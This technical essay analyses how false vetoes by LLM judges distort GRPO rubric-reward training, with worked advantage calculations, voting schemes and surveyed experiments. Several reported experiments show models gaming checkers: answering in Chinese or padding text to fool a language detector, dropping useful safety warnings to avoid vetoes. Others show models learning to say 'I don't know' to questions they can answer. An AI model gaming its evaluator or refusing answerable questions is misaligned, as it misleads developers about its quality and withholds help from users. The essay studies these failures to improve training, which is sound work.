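Adding more veto items makes the problem worse. Suppose a rubric has five independent veto items, and only 1 percent of responses violate any of them. The judge wrongly vetoes about 14 percent of the clean responses, and only about 6 percent of the vetoed responses contain a real violation.

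How often the item fires is a misleading measure of this change. At a base rate of 20 percent, the item in the table fires on 20.4 percent of responses, which happens to be almost exactly right. At a base rate of 1 percent, it fires on 3.9 percent, nearly four times the true share. The firing rate can never fall below about 3 percent, even if the model stops committing violations. A developer who watches only this rate could conclude that the model needs more training to remove the remaining violations, when most of the remaining vetoes are judge errors.

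The judge's error rates may also change. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes look more convincing. If a veto item's recall also fell to 17 percent, its precision at a base rate of 1 percent would drop from 23 percent to about 5 percent. The size of the effect in a training run is uncertain because the comparison used different models, not one model at different stages of training.

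An item with low precision may still deserve its veto. The violations may be rare because the veto punishes them, and they could return if a developer removed it. One missed piece of dangerous advice may also be worse than several false vetoes. But while precision is at 23 percent, most of the vetoes push the model away from responses that don't contain the violation.

### One GRPO group with a single error

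Under GRPO, an error on one response also affects the others in its group. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt, none contains a violation, and their true rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

The eight rewards average 0.7. Their distances from the average are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and the squares of these distances add up to 0.12. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.122. The best response has an advantage of 0.2 / 0.122, or +1.63, and the worst has −1.63. This calculation uses the definition of advantage in Bay and Yearick (2026), *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Some programs divide the sum of squares by seven instead of eight, which makes every advantage in the group about 6 percent smaller but leaves the comparisons unchanged.

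If the judge wrongly vetoes the best response, its reward falls from 0.9 to 0, the group average falls to 0.5875, and the standard deviation almost doubles to 0.242. If the judge instead gets one ordinary item wrong on the same response, its reward falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The table compares the resulting advantages in the two cases.

| True reward | Advantage, no errors | Advantage, best response vetoed | Advantage, one ordinary error on the best response |
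|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.63 | −2.43 | +1.07 |
| 0.8 (two responses) | +0.82 | +0.88 | +1.07 |
| 0.7 (two responses) | 0 | +0.46 | +0.12 |
| 0.6 (two responses) | −0.82 | +0.05 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | −1.63 | −0.36 | −1.78 |

The ordinary error lowers the best response's advantage from +1.63 to +1.07, but the model still learns to write more like that response. With the false veto, GRPO discourages the best response more strongly than it would have discouraged the worst one without the error.

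The false veto also distorts the advantages of the other seven responses, which the judge scored correctly. The two responses worth 0.6 should count as below average, but GRPO now slightly encourages them. The worst response is discouraged much less, with an advantage of −0.36 instead of −1.63. Because the standard deviation has grown, the difference in advantage between a response worth 0.8 and one worth 0.5 shrinks from 2.45 to 1.24, so the model learns only about half as much about what separates them.

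The damage depends on which response the judge wrongly vetoes. If it vetoes the worst response, that response's advantage falls from −1.63 to −2.46 but keeps the right sign. The group's ranking stays correct, but the best response's advantage drops to +1.01.

False vetoes affect many groups even when the judge is accurate. If the judge wrongly triggers each veto item 3 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, 22 percent of clean groups of eight contain at least one false veto with one veto item, and 70 percent do with five.

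Training can still move in the right direction despite these errors. If the errors are random and the judge scores the other seven responses correctly, the best response has an advantage of +1.63 in 97 percent of cases and −2.43 in 3 percent. The average is +1.51, so over many prompts training still mostly reinforces the best responses. Systematic errors don't average out this way. If the judge vetoes every answer that contains the sentence "Do not give aspirin to a child", such answers receive a negative advantage every time they are compared with answers that leave it out. The training experiments in the next section test how much the difference between random and systematic errors matters.

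*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies judges that weigh the interests of several groups of people, argues that larger error variance leads GRPO to give more responses an advantage with the wrong sign. Its formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so most rewards are slightly wrong. False vetoes instead leave most rewards unaffected and make a few completely wrong, and a developer who looks only at the typical error could easily overlook these errors.

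A single error does less damage in a larger group. Suppose the model writes 16 responses, with each reward in the example occurring twice, and the judge wrongly vetoes one of the two responses worth 0.9. Its advantage is −3.22, but each response has half as much influence on the update as in a group of eight, so the total push against it is about a third smaller. The other response worth 0.9 keeps an advantage of +1.28, so the model still gets one correct example of a very good answer. But a group of 16 is also more likely to contain a false veto, with a probability of 39 percent when the rubric has one veto item.

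This dilution depends on the errors being independent within the group, and they may not be. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined about 25,000 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model wrote to mathematics problems. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. By a standard formula, eight answers with that correlation carry as much independent information about the errors as 1.7 answers would:

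8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots, though prompt difficulty may explain part of it.

When errors are correlated, fewer groups contain a false veto, but those that do are more likely to contain several. If the judge vetoes both the response worth 0.9 and one of those worth 0.8, even the worst response in the example gets a slightly positive advantage (+0.04). Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as an open question, so it isn't known how much a larger group helps in real training.

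Xin also recalculated the advantages with four rule-based checkers and counted how often two checkers disagreed about the sign of an advantage. The pair that disagreed most did so in only 0.83 percent of groups, so the choice among similar checkers can have little effect on most groups. This comparison does not measure the harm from errors that all four checkers share.

### When the size of the deduction stops mattering

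In the worked group, the false veto changes the best response's advantage by about 4.06, and the ordinary error changes it by 0.56. This roughly sevenfold difference is close to the eightfold difference in lost reward for a response worth 0.8, but it depends on the other responses having different rewards. If all the responses in a group would otherwise be tied, a small deduction from one of them distorts the advantages exactly as much as a total one.

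Suppose all eight responses deserve 0.8 and the judge makes one error that lowers one response's reward by L. That response is then 7L/8 below the new average, and the standard deviation is √7 × L/8. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation cancels L and gives an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65. The other seven responses each get about +0.38. These advantages are the same whether the judge lowered the reward by 0.1 through an ordinary error or by 0.8 through a false veto.

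*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for a model that recommends films and books. The researchers considered rewarding each title by the share of people in an online thread who had suggested it. If seven of eight lists contain no suggested title and the eighth contains a title that only one person in 40 suggested, the eighth list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had suggested it. One training run with this reward diverged, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled list length, so they treat the calculation as a worst case.

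Groups of responses with tied rewards probably become more common late in training. In *Rubric Dropout* by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), a Qwen3-8B model trained on medical rubrics earned an average of 98 percent of the available reward between steps 400 and 600. At that level many responses must have nearly the same reward, so even one wrong verdict on an ordinary item could produce a large advantage. A smaller veto penalty would not prevent this, because GRPO enlarges even small differences in reward.

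Some training methods leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced one of them, Dr. GRPO, to remove a bias it attributes to the division. The advantage is then simply the reward minus the group average, and the size of the deduction matters directly:

| Group and error | Advantage of the affected response with division | Without division |
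|---|---|---|
| Tied at 0.8, one ordinary error | −2.65 | −0.09 |
| Tied at 0.8, one false veto | −2.65 | −0.70 |
| Worked group, ordinary error on the best response | +1.07 | +0.11 |
| Worked group, best response vetoed | −2.43 | −0.59 |

Without the division, the false veto in the tied group does eight times as much damage as the ordinary error. A veto that left some credit would therefore reduce the damage in proportion to the credit left.

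Removing the division does not protect against hard vetoes, though, and in the worked group it increases the false veto's influence relative to correct signals. Without division, the largest correct advantage is 0.20, and the false veto produces one almost three times as large. With division, the false veto's advantage is only about one and a half times the largest correct one. The simpler formula does preserve the differences among the other responses, so those worth 0.8 and 0.5 remain 0.3 apart whatever happens to the best one.

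Filtering out tied groups also amplifies judge errors. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all responses have the same reward. Suppose a model has mastered a prompt, so all eight responses in each group deserve a perfect score under an all-pass reward. If the judge wrongly fails 3 percent of responses, the filter discards the 78 percent of groups that the judge scored correctly and keeps the 22 percent with at least one error, so every remaining comparison for that prompt is wrong.

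The resulting updates are not small either. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the strength of a GRPO update from one prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When one of eight responses fails, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with a maximum of 0.5 when half fail. A group that should have produced no update therefore produces one with about two thirds of the maximum strength.

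### When the judge vetoes the whole group

If the judge vetoes all eight responses, each gets a reward of 0 and therefore an advantage of 0, even if the responses differ greatly in quality. The model may still change slightly because, as Xin notes, GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, a separate term that pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself and does not depend on the advantages.

Independent false vetoes almost never remove the credit from a whole group. At a rate of 3 percent, the probability that all eight clean responses are vetoed is less than one in a trillion. Correlated errors make this outcome realistic. If one shared misreading decided the verdict for the whole group 53 percent of the time, the judge would wrongly veto every response in about 1.6 percent of clean groups. A faulty item can veto the whole group on every attempt. If an item for the fever prompt forbids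 any mention of aspirin and all eight answers warn against aspirin, they all lose their credit, and the model never learns which answer gives the best dose.

Correct vetoes can also remove the training signal from a group. Early in training, all eight answers might actually recommend aspirin. The hard gate then gives the same reward to an otherwise excellent answer and one that is wrong throughout. The model gets no reward for improving the rest of the answer until at least one answer in the group avoids the violation.

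Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are already common with simple right-or-wrong rewards. From the success rates of about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. In Xin's data, about 65 percent of groups had identical rewards. Most of these ties could come from problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, so the percentages don't measure judge error. Ordinary rubric rewards have more possible values and should produce fewer ties, but a veto triggered for every answer in a group removes that benefit.

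A group in which the judge vetoes all but one response is worse than a group that gives no training signal. The only response that keeps any credit gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, whether its reward is 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose seven answers to the fever prompt warn the parent against aspirin, and a keyword check vetoes all seven for mentioning it. The eighth answer is vague and incomplete but doesn't mention aspirin. GRPO then pushes the model towards that answer as strongly as it can, and away from the seven that gave the warning.

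## What training experiments show about wrongly rejected responses

A single false veto can make training discourage the best response in a group instead of reinforcing it. But a training run makes thousands of updates, and the errors may cancel out. To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same rubric reward with a hard gate, make the gate wrongly fire on a known share of clean responses for one of them, and compare the two. No one appears to have published this comparison. Gupta and Joshi describe no such experiment in their survey, and Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), who experimented with arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, name rubric rewards as a next step.

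We therefore have to infer the effects of false vetoes from experiments with other rewards. Most of these experiments use tasks with a right answer and a reward of 1 or 0, so a wrong rejection removes the whole reward, as a false veto does. But such a reward doesn't distinguish between correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether a model still learns to prefer an excellent answer to an adequate one.

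### How much signal random errors leave

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct answers and wrongly accepts 20 percent of incorrect ones. Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average and incorrect ones 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. If the errors are random, the gap is always

J = 1 − (share of correct answers rejected) − (share of incorrect answers accepted)

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group average from every reward, so only the gap affects what the model learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor and uses it to correct rewards for known error rates.

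Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J means for a whole training run. In their simplest model every response is either good or bad, and p is the share of bad ones. Under GRPO, p falls at a speed proportional to

J × p² × (1 − p)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad responses eventually disappear. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, the model learns to give bad responses. Random errors thus change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J stays above zero. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with different amounts of injected error, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as the theory predicts.

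Wrong rejections slow the last stage of training most. The share of bad responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without them, where t is the number of training steps, but only in proportion to 1/t if they occur at any constant rate. Cutting the remaining share to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many. This is because wrong rejections keep the rewards varying even when nearly every response is good, and GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which weakens the useful signal.

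For a veto item, J equals recall minus the false-veto rate, so a judge with 90 percent recall and a 3 percent false-veto rate has a J of 0.87. If two responses would both earn r on the other criteria and only one contains the violation, their average rewards differ by 0.87r. Training therefore discourages the violation almost as strongly as it would with a perfect judge.

That figure is too reassuring because J describes average rewards and omits the noise that false vetoes add to comparisons between clean responses. It also doesn't account for the base rate, which veto precision depends on.

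The theory also assumes that errors do not depend on the response. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that violated this assumption by accepting wrong sums close to the right answer. Training stalled below the level it reached with a perfect checker. They then cut the accepted range in half, so that it lay entirely above or below the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, which means a higher J, but the trained models did worse. The one-sided errors probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

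### Training runs with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters which verdicts are wrong. They trained models on short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed, much like a rubric with three equally weighted criteria. They flipped some test results, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. The table shows the best validation score, as a percentage of the maximum, at a 10 percent flip rate.

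| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for all programs in the group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's result for all programs in the group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for one program | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test's result for one program | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flips that affected a whole group at once did little damage. For Qwen3 8B, scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the error-free runs at every flip rate tested up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 percent, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

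Whole-group flips do little harm because they leave the comparison within each group either intact or completely reversed. At a flip rate of 20 percent, four groups in five push training in the right direction and one pushes it in the opposite direction, so the net push is 60 percent of what it would be without errors. Errors on single programs scramble the order within a group, and in these runs they caused losses of 3.0 to 4.6 points.

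A random false veto is most like flipping all of one program's test results, since a flawless program's reward drops from 1 to 0. (Unlike a false veto, this flip also gives full credit to a program that fails every test.) Flipping a single test result resembles an error on an ordinary criterion. For a flawless program, flipping all the results produces three times as much variance in the reward as flipping single results, so it should do more harm. It did for GLM4 9B, whose score fell by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for single-test flips, but not for Qwen3 8B, whose score fell by 3.6 points, compared with 4.6.

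This is the closest thing to a published comparison between a total and a partial error, and it does not clearly show that the total error is worse. The evidence is also weak because there were only one or two runs per cell and three tests per problem. With ten criteria, the variance would differ tenfold.

One run in the same study closely resembles a judge that vetoes whole groups at random. Plesner and colleagues marked all of a group's passed tests as failed half of the time, and all of its failed tests as passed 5 percent of the time. As a result, every program in about half of the groups got the same test score, and the model learned nothing from those groups' test results. The best score was still 89.6 percent, compared with 89.2 percent when both error rates were 5 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but random vetoes of whole groups seem to waste computation without training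 the model toward worse answers. The experimenters drew new errors each time a problem came up, so every problem eventually gave a usable signal, whereas a faulty veto item would remove the signal from the same prompt every time.

Other experiments with random errors also show a good deal of tolerance, within limits:

- Egashira and colleagues rejected half of all correct answers to arithmetic problems at random. This slowed training but had little effect on the final score, although, as Gupta and Joshi note, one of the two models ended somewhat lower.
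- In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of mathematics questions. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.85 percent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning.
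- In the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, again as the survey reports them, models trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were undeserved credit. The score without errors was 20.8.

The last result suggests that a missed rejection does somewhat more harm than a wrong rejection at the same J. It also shows that errors which only slow training can still leave a developer with a worse model if training has to stop after a fixed number of steps.

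Wrong rejections by real checkers also measurably lower scores after training. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues compared training on a rule-based checker's verdicts with training in which a small model restored credit to correct answers the checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 51.82 with the checker alone and 54.46 with the small model added. The loss of 2.6 points is similar to the losses from random errors on single programs, but the two studies used different tasks and error rates.

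### The case for cheap judges

The best evidence that training on rubrics tolerates a poor judge comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They screened 52 models as judges and kept 12, which they used to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics. They also trained the largest on legal and financial rubrics. They used three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as the reference. They measured how often each judge was right about a single criterion, and they also graded the trained models. The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical tasks.

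| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference on single criteria | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| (no training) | | 0.16 |

Training with a judge that disagreed with the reference on 35 percent of verdicts produced a slightly better model than training with one that disagreed on 19 percent. Even training with LFM2 as the judge, whose verdicts were correct about half the time, improved the model.

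Good judges could also be cheap. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all three subjects, the models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored about 1 point below the best result from any judge. Grok 4.20, one of the more expensive judges, did slightly better than Gemma 4 26B on the full set of medical tasks (0.46 compared with 0.45) and slightly worse on the hard ones.

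The study also found that some judges made models worse. Training with LFM2 as the judge lowered the smallest model's score from 0.08 to 0.03 and shortened its answers to about one token, roughly a word. Qwen3 8B's verdicts matched the reference as often as those of some successful judges, but all three models trained on them fell below their starting scores. The researchers could not explain why. They also ran no controlled repeats, so small differences between judges could be due to chance.

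Some of the gains may come from longer answers. In the legal and financial runs, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to almost the 5,000-token limit, whichever judge was used. The study does not establish how much of the added text was useful.

The case is strong for the reward the researchers used, because they replaced only the judge, trained on real rubrics and covered three professional subjects. A developer with a similar reward has good reason to try a cheap judge first.

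### Does the case extend to vetoes?

The reward in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is a weighted sum with no veto. Criteria for bad behaviour subtract points but can't cancel all the points earned on other criteria. A task has 11 to 18 criteria on average, so one wrong verdict moves the score by only a small fraction.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate judge in the table, wrongly failed 13 percent of the criteria that responses met. Its other figures imply that it wrongly passed roughly 15 percent of those they did not meet. Suppose it compares two clean responses on a rubric with 15 equal criteria, of which the better response meets 12 and the worse one 9. Now add veto items worded as compliance, such as "The response does not recommend aspirin", and suppose the judge wrongly fails these 13 percent of the time as well. If all errors are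 independent, the judge ranks the two responses as follows, with ties making up the rest:

| Veto items | Better response ranked higher | Worse response ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 8% |
| One | 73% | 17% |
| Five | 45% | 27% |

With a plain sum, the judge gets the order wrong in one comparison in 13. That error rate more than doubles with one veto item. With five veto items, the judge wrongly vetoes half of all clean responses, and in a quarter of comparisons it vetoes both responses.

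The calculation shows that a judge can be good enough for a weighted sum and still be a poor choice for a veto, so the study's results should not reassure a developer who uses a hard gate. Random errors of this size might only slow training, however, because the better response still wins more often than it loses. A judge may also be more accurate on a simple prohibition than on the average medical criterion.

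Gupta and Joshi report that judges needed to be more accurate in research where a single verdict normally decides the whole reward. Training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left a model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. In the rubric study, judges with 65 to 81 percent accuracy often produced large gains. The tasks and models also differed, but we would expect this contrast if summing many verdicts protects training from a judge's mistakes.

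A low rate of wrong rejections isn't enough either. In the coding experiments, Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges. The 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter judges both accepted more than 90 percent of the results they should have accepted, but the smaller one also accepted more results it should have rejected. The model trained with the smaller judge peaked early at 70.4 percent and then declined, while the one trained with the larger judge reached 87.1 percent. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment does not isolate the cause of the difference. Still, the results suggest that making a judge more lenient about everything is a risky way to reduce false vetoes.

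### When the model learns to avoid the judge

In most noise experiments, the errors change each time the model attempts a problem, while a real checker repeats the same errors. These repeated errors are not always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small models with coding tests that always accepted certain wrong programs. This raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the models scored only 0.20 points below models trained with stricter tests. The share of wrong programs that earned credit didn't grow during training, so the models apparently didn't learn to exploit the weak tests.

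A model can respond to wrong rejections by avoiding whatever the judge rejects. Egashira and colleagues observed this in two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which they trained to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20 to 90 percent. They then made the checker reject every correct answer that contained a common mark for setting off formulas. The models first stopped using the mark, then learned the arithmetic, and ended with nearly the same score as with the perfect checker.

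A more extreme checker rejected every answer in English. At the start, almost all correct answers failed, but both models learned to avoid rejection. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-detection program to misclassify the text.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic wrong rejections, like random ones, mostly cause delay, while systematic undeserved credit can ruin a model. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6 percent when a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6 percent for normal training.

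This comparison seems to favour a strict veto over a lenient one, but that result depends on the arithmetic task, where a model can drop a formatting mark without making its answer worse. If a judge instead vetoes answers that contain useful content, such as a warning against giving aspirin to a feverish child, a model can learn to recover its reward by leaving the warning out, which makes its answers worse.

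The loss from wrong rejections would not be visible in the reward. In the experiment with English answers, the rate of wrong rejections started near 100 percent and fell quickly because the model changed its behaviour, not because the checker improved. A developer who sees false vetoes become rarer during training could wrongly conclude that the judge has improved.

How easily a model gives up a useful feature depends on what the judge's error costs. Suppose an answer with the warning deserves 0.8, of which 0.1 is credit for the warning, and the judge vetoes a share v of such answers. The average rewards are then

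with the warning: 0.8 × (1 − v)

without the warning: 0.7

Leaving the warning out earns more reward on average once v exceeds 12.5 percent. If the same mistake only removed the ordinary 0.1 credit for the warning, the answer with the warning would earn 0.8 − 0.1v on average. That is never less than 0.7, so dropping the warning would not increase the average reward. A misreading that triggers a veto can therefore remove more reward than the misread content adds.

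This can be hard to see from an item's average false-veto rate. If a tenth of clean answers contain the warning and the judge vetoes 30 percent of those, the overall false-veto rate is only 3 percent. But the 30 percent rate for answers with the warning is far above the 12.5 percent at which omitting it raises the expected reward.

The model can escape a wrong veto only if it sometimes writes an answer without the rejected feature. Rad and colleagues note that this kind of training strengthens responses the model already gives and can't create ones it never tries. Egashira and colleagues write that training can at best plateau in a subject where the checker rejects everything. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, similarly reports that making rewards for good behaviour depend on a correct answer stopped its model from gaming those rewards, but only because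 a fair share of answers passed this gate.

### How a judge's doubt becomes a refusal

A model can also learn to avoid a whole subject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer everything, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted 35 percent of the untrained model's answers.

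One of these judges, Qwen3.5-9B, was slightly uncertain about the capitals of former states. It gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96 percent chance of being correct, but the strict setting required more than 98 percent. The 750 training questions included 12 about former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

Before training, Llama could name 187 capitals of former states that were not among the training questions. After training, it answered "I don't know" when asked for 98 percent of them, though it still named the capitals of present-day states. It could still produce most of the answers it had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named the right capital in 94 percent of those cases.

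To check that the few rejected answers caused this, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the ones on the 12 questions:

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four wrong rejections in 750 questions made Llama refuse most questions in a subject it knew. The effect also appeared at a milder setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as an answer key would. At that setting, Llama's refusals rose from 5 to 90 percent when the judge rejected all 12 answers instead of none.

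The trained models refused more than their judges would have. Llama refused between 62 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Slight uncertainty in the judge had become a general rule of refusal in the model. By contrast, when a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, and only about 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions.

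Models trained with strict judges refused to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally frequent random rejections. The usual statistics therefore did not show that the strict judges had concentrated the refusals on certain subjects. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this, because the judges were unsure about the same subjects.

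Wrong rejections spread over all subjects can teach a model to refuse questions in general. On a third set of questions, the answer key rejected 37 to 39 percent of right answers because its lists of accepted answers were too short. If a right answer is rejected 38 percent of the time, answering earns more on average than the safe 0.5 for "I don't know" only when the model is more than 81 percent sure. Llama learned to say "I don't know" to 70 percent of new questions, and in four of six Qwen runs the final model said it to every question. This result limits what the reassuring experiments on random errors show, because the models in those experiments had no safe alternative to answering.

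Rubric rewards rarely give credit for "I don't know", but a vague answer can serve the same purpose by avoiding a veto. Suppose a veto item forbids dangerous doses, and the judge often mistakes a correct dose of paracetamol for a dangerous one. A model that advises parents to "ask a pharmacist about the dose" loses the credit for the dose but never triggers the veto. If the result of the experiment with capitals carries over, the model might then also stop giving doses for other medicines, including those the judge assesses correctly.

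A hard gate guards against the most extreme form of avoidance, which is doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for how a model carries out a task, found that training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. Doing nothing is the surest way to avoid a penalty. Under a hard gate, however, an empty answer earns no more than a vetoed one, because it meets no useful criterion. The greater risk is that the model learns to leave out the content that the judge misreads while keeping most of the credit.

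No one yet knows whether models generalize this way when they write long answers. Yue and Vance tested only short factual questions, apart from one attempt with a task about refusing requests. That attempt was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

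## Confirming a violation with repeated votes

When the judge reports a violation, a training system can send it the same item and response again and cancel the reward only if enough of the verdicts find a violation. If the first check finds none, the response keeps its credit. In the fever example, a judge that once mistakes "Do not give aspirin to a child" for a recommendation may read the sentence correctly the next time, and answer A then keeps its 0.8.

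### Two of three or three of three

Suppose again that the judge wrongly reports a violation in 3 percent of clean responses and catches 90 percent of real violations, and that its mistakes are independent from one call to the next. The probability of three wrong reports on a clean response is 0.03³, or about 0.003 percent. The probability of at least two wrong reports in three calls is

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ = 0.0026, or 0.26 percent

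Replacing 0.03 with 0.9 and 0.97 with 0.1 in the same formulas gives the recall. The last column shows veto precision when 1 percent of responses contain the violation.

| Votes needed for a veto | False-veto rate | Recall | Veto precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 3% | 90% | 23% |
| Two of three | 0.26% | 97.2% | 79% |
| Three of three | 0.003% | 72.9% | 99.6% |

A majority vote reduces both false vetoes and missed violations, because a single verdict is usually right about both clean and violating responses. Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false vetoes, but the judge then has to catch a real violation three times in a row, so 27 percent of violating responses keep all their credit, compared with 10 percent under a single verdict.

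Whether to require a majority or a unanimous vote depends on the fault. When errors are random, training discourages a violation in proportion to J, the recall minus the false-veto rate. J is 0.87 with one vote, 0.97 with two of three and only 0.73 with three of three. A majority is safer for dangerous advice. Unanimity suits rare, fairly harmless faults, where the main concern is wrongly vetoing good responses.

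Either rule also keeps wrong vetoes rare when a rubric has several veto items, as long as the votes are independent. With five items and one vote each, the judge wrongly vetoes 14.1 percent of clean responses. Requiring two votes out of three on each item lowers that share to 1.3 percent.

### Stopping at the first pass

Under the unanimous rule, a single "no violation" verdict settles the matter, so the system can stop there. A clean response needs a second call only if the first verdict is wrong, and a third only if the first two are:

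1 + 0.03 + 0.03² = 1.03 calls on average

A violating response needs 2.71 calls on average, but few responses commit the violation. If 5 percent do, the average over all responses is 1.11 calls.

A majority vote of three needs at least two judge calls, and a third if they disagree, because two later verdicts could outvote the first. To save calls, a developer can stop if the first call finds no violation, and otherwise make up to two more calls to get one confirmation. A violation still needs two votes of three, but this shortcut loses the majority vote's gain in recall, because no later call can catch a violation that the first one missed.

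| Rule | False-veto rate | Recall | Average calls at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 3% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Two of three, full majority | 0.26% | 97.2% | 2.06 |
| First vote, then one confirmation in up to two calls | 0.18% | 89.1% | 1.11 |
| Three of three, stopping at the first pass | 0.003% | 72.9% | 1.11 |

The third rule is a good default when calls are expensive. It removes 94 percent of the false vetoes and lowers recall by less than one point. But the full majority is often affordable too, because only veto items need repeated votes. If one criterion in ten is a veto item and every criterion has its own call, a full majority on that item raises the judge's total calls by about a tenth.

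### Mistakes that recur on every call

All these figures assume that the judge's errors are independent from one vote to the next. Suppose instead that 1 percent of clean responses contain something the judge always misreads, and that it misreads the rest at random, just often enough to keep the single-vote error rate at 3 percent.

| Votes needed for a veto | False-veto rate, independent errors | False-veto rate, 1% always misjudged |
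|---|---|---|
| One of one | 3% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| Three of three | 0.003% | 1.00% |
| Ten of ten | practically 0 | 1.00% |

Repeated votes cannot bring the share of good responses that the judge wrongly vetoes below 1 percent. If 1 percent of all responses commit the violation, a judge with that error rate cancels about as many good responses as bad ones, even if it catches every violation.

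Some responses fall between these extremes, and the judge misreads them often but not always. If it misreads a clean response in 70 percent of calls, a majority vote over three calls vetoes that response 78 percent of the time, which is worse than a single vote. Requiring all three votes to agree reduces the rate to 34 percent.

In the previous section's example, a model earns more by leaving out the aspirin warning once the judge vetoes more than 12.5 percent of answers that contain it. Suppose the judge misreads each such answer in 30 percent of calls. Requiring a majority of three votes lowers the veto rate on these answers to 21.6 percent, so the model still earns more by leaving out the warning. Requiring all three votes lowers it to 2.7 percent, so the model earns more by including the warning. But if the judge always misreads the same 30 percent of these answers, the veto rate stays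 at 30 percent under either rule.

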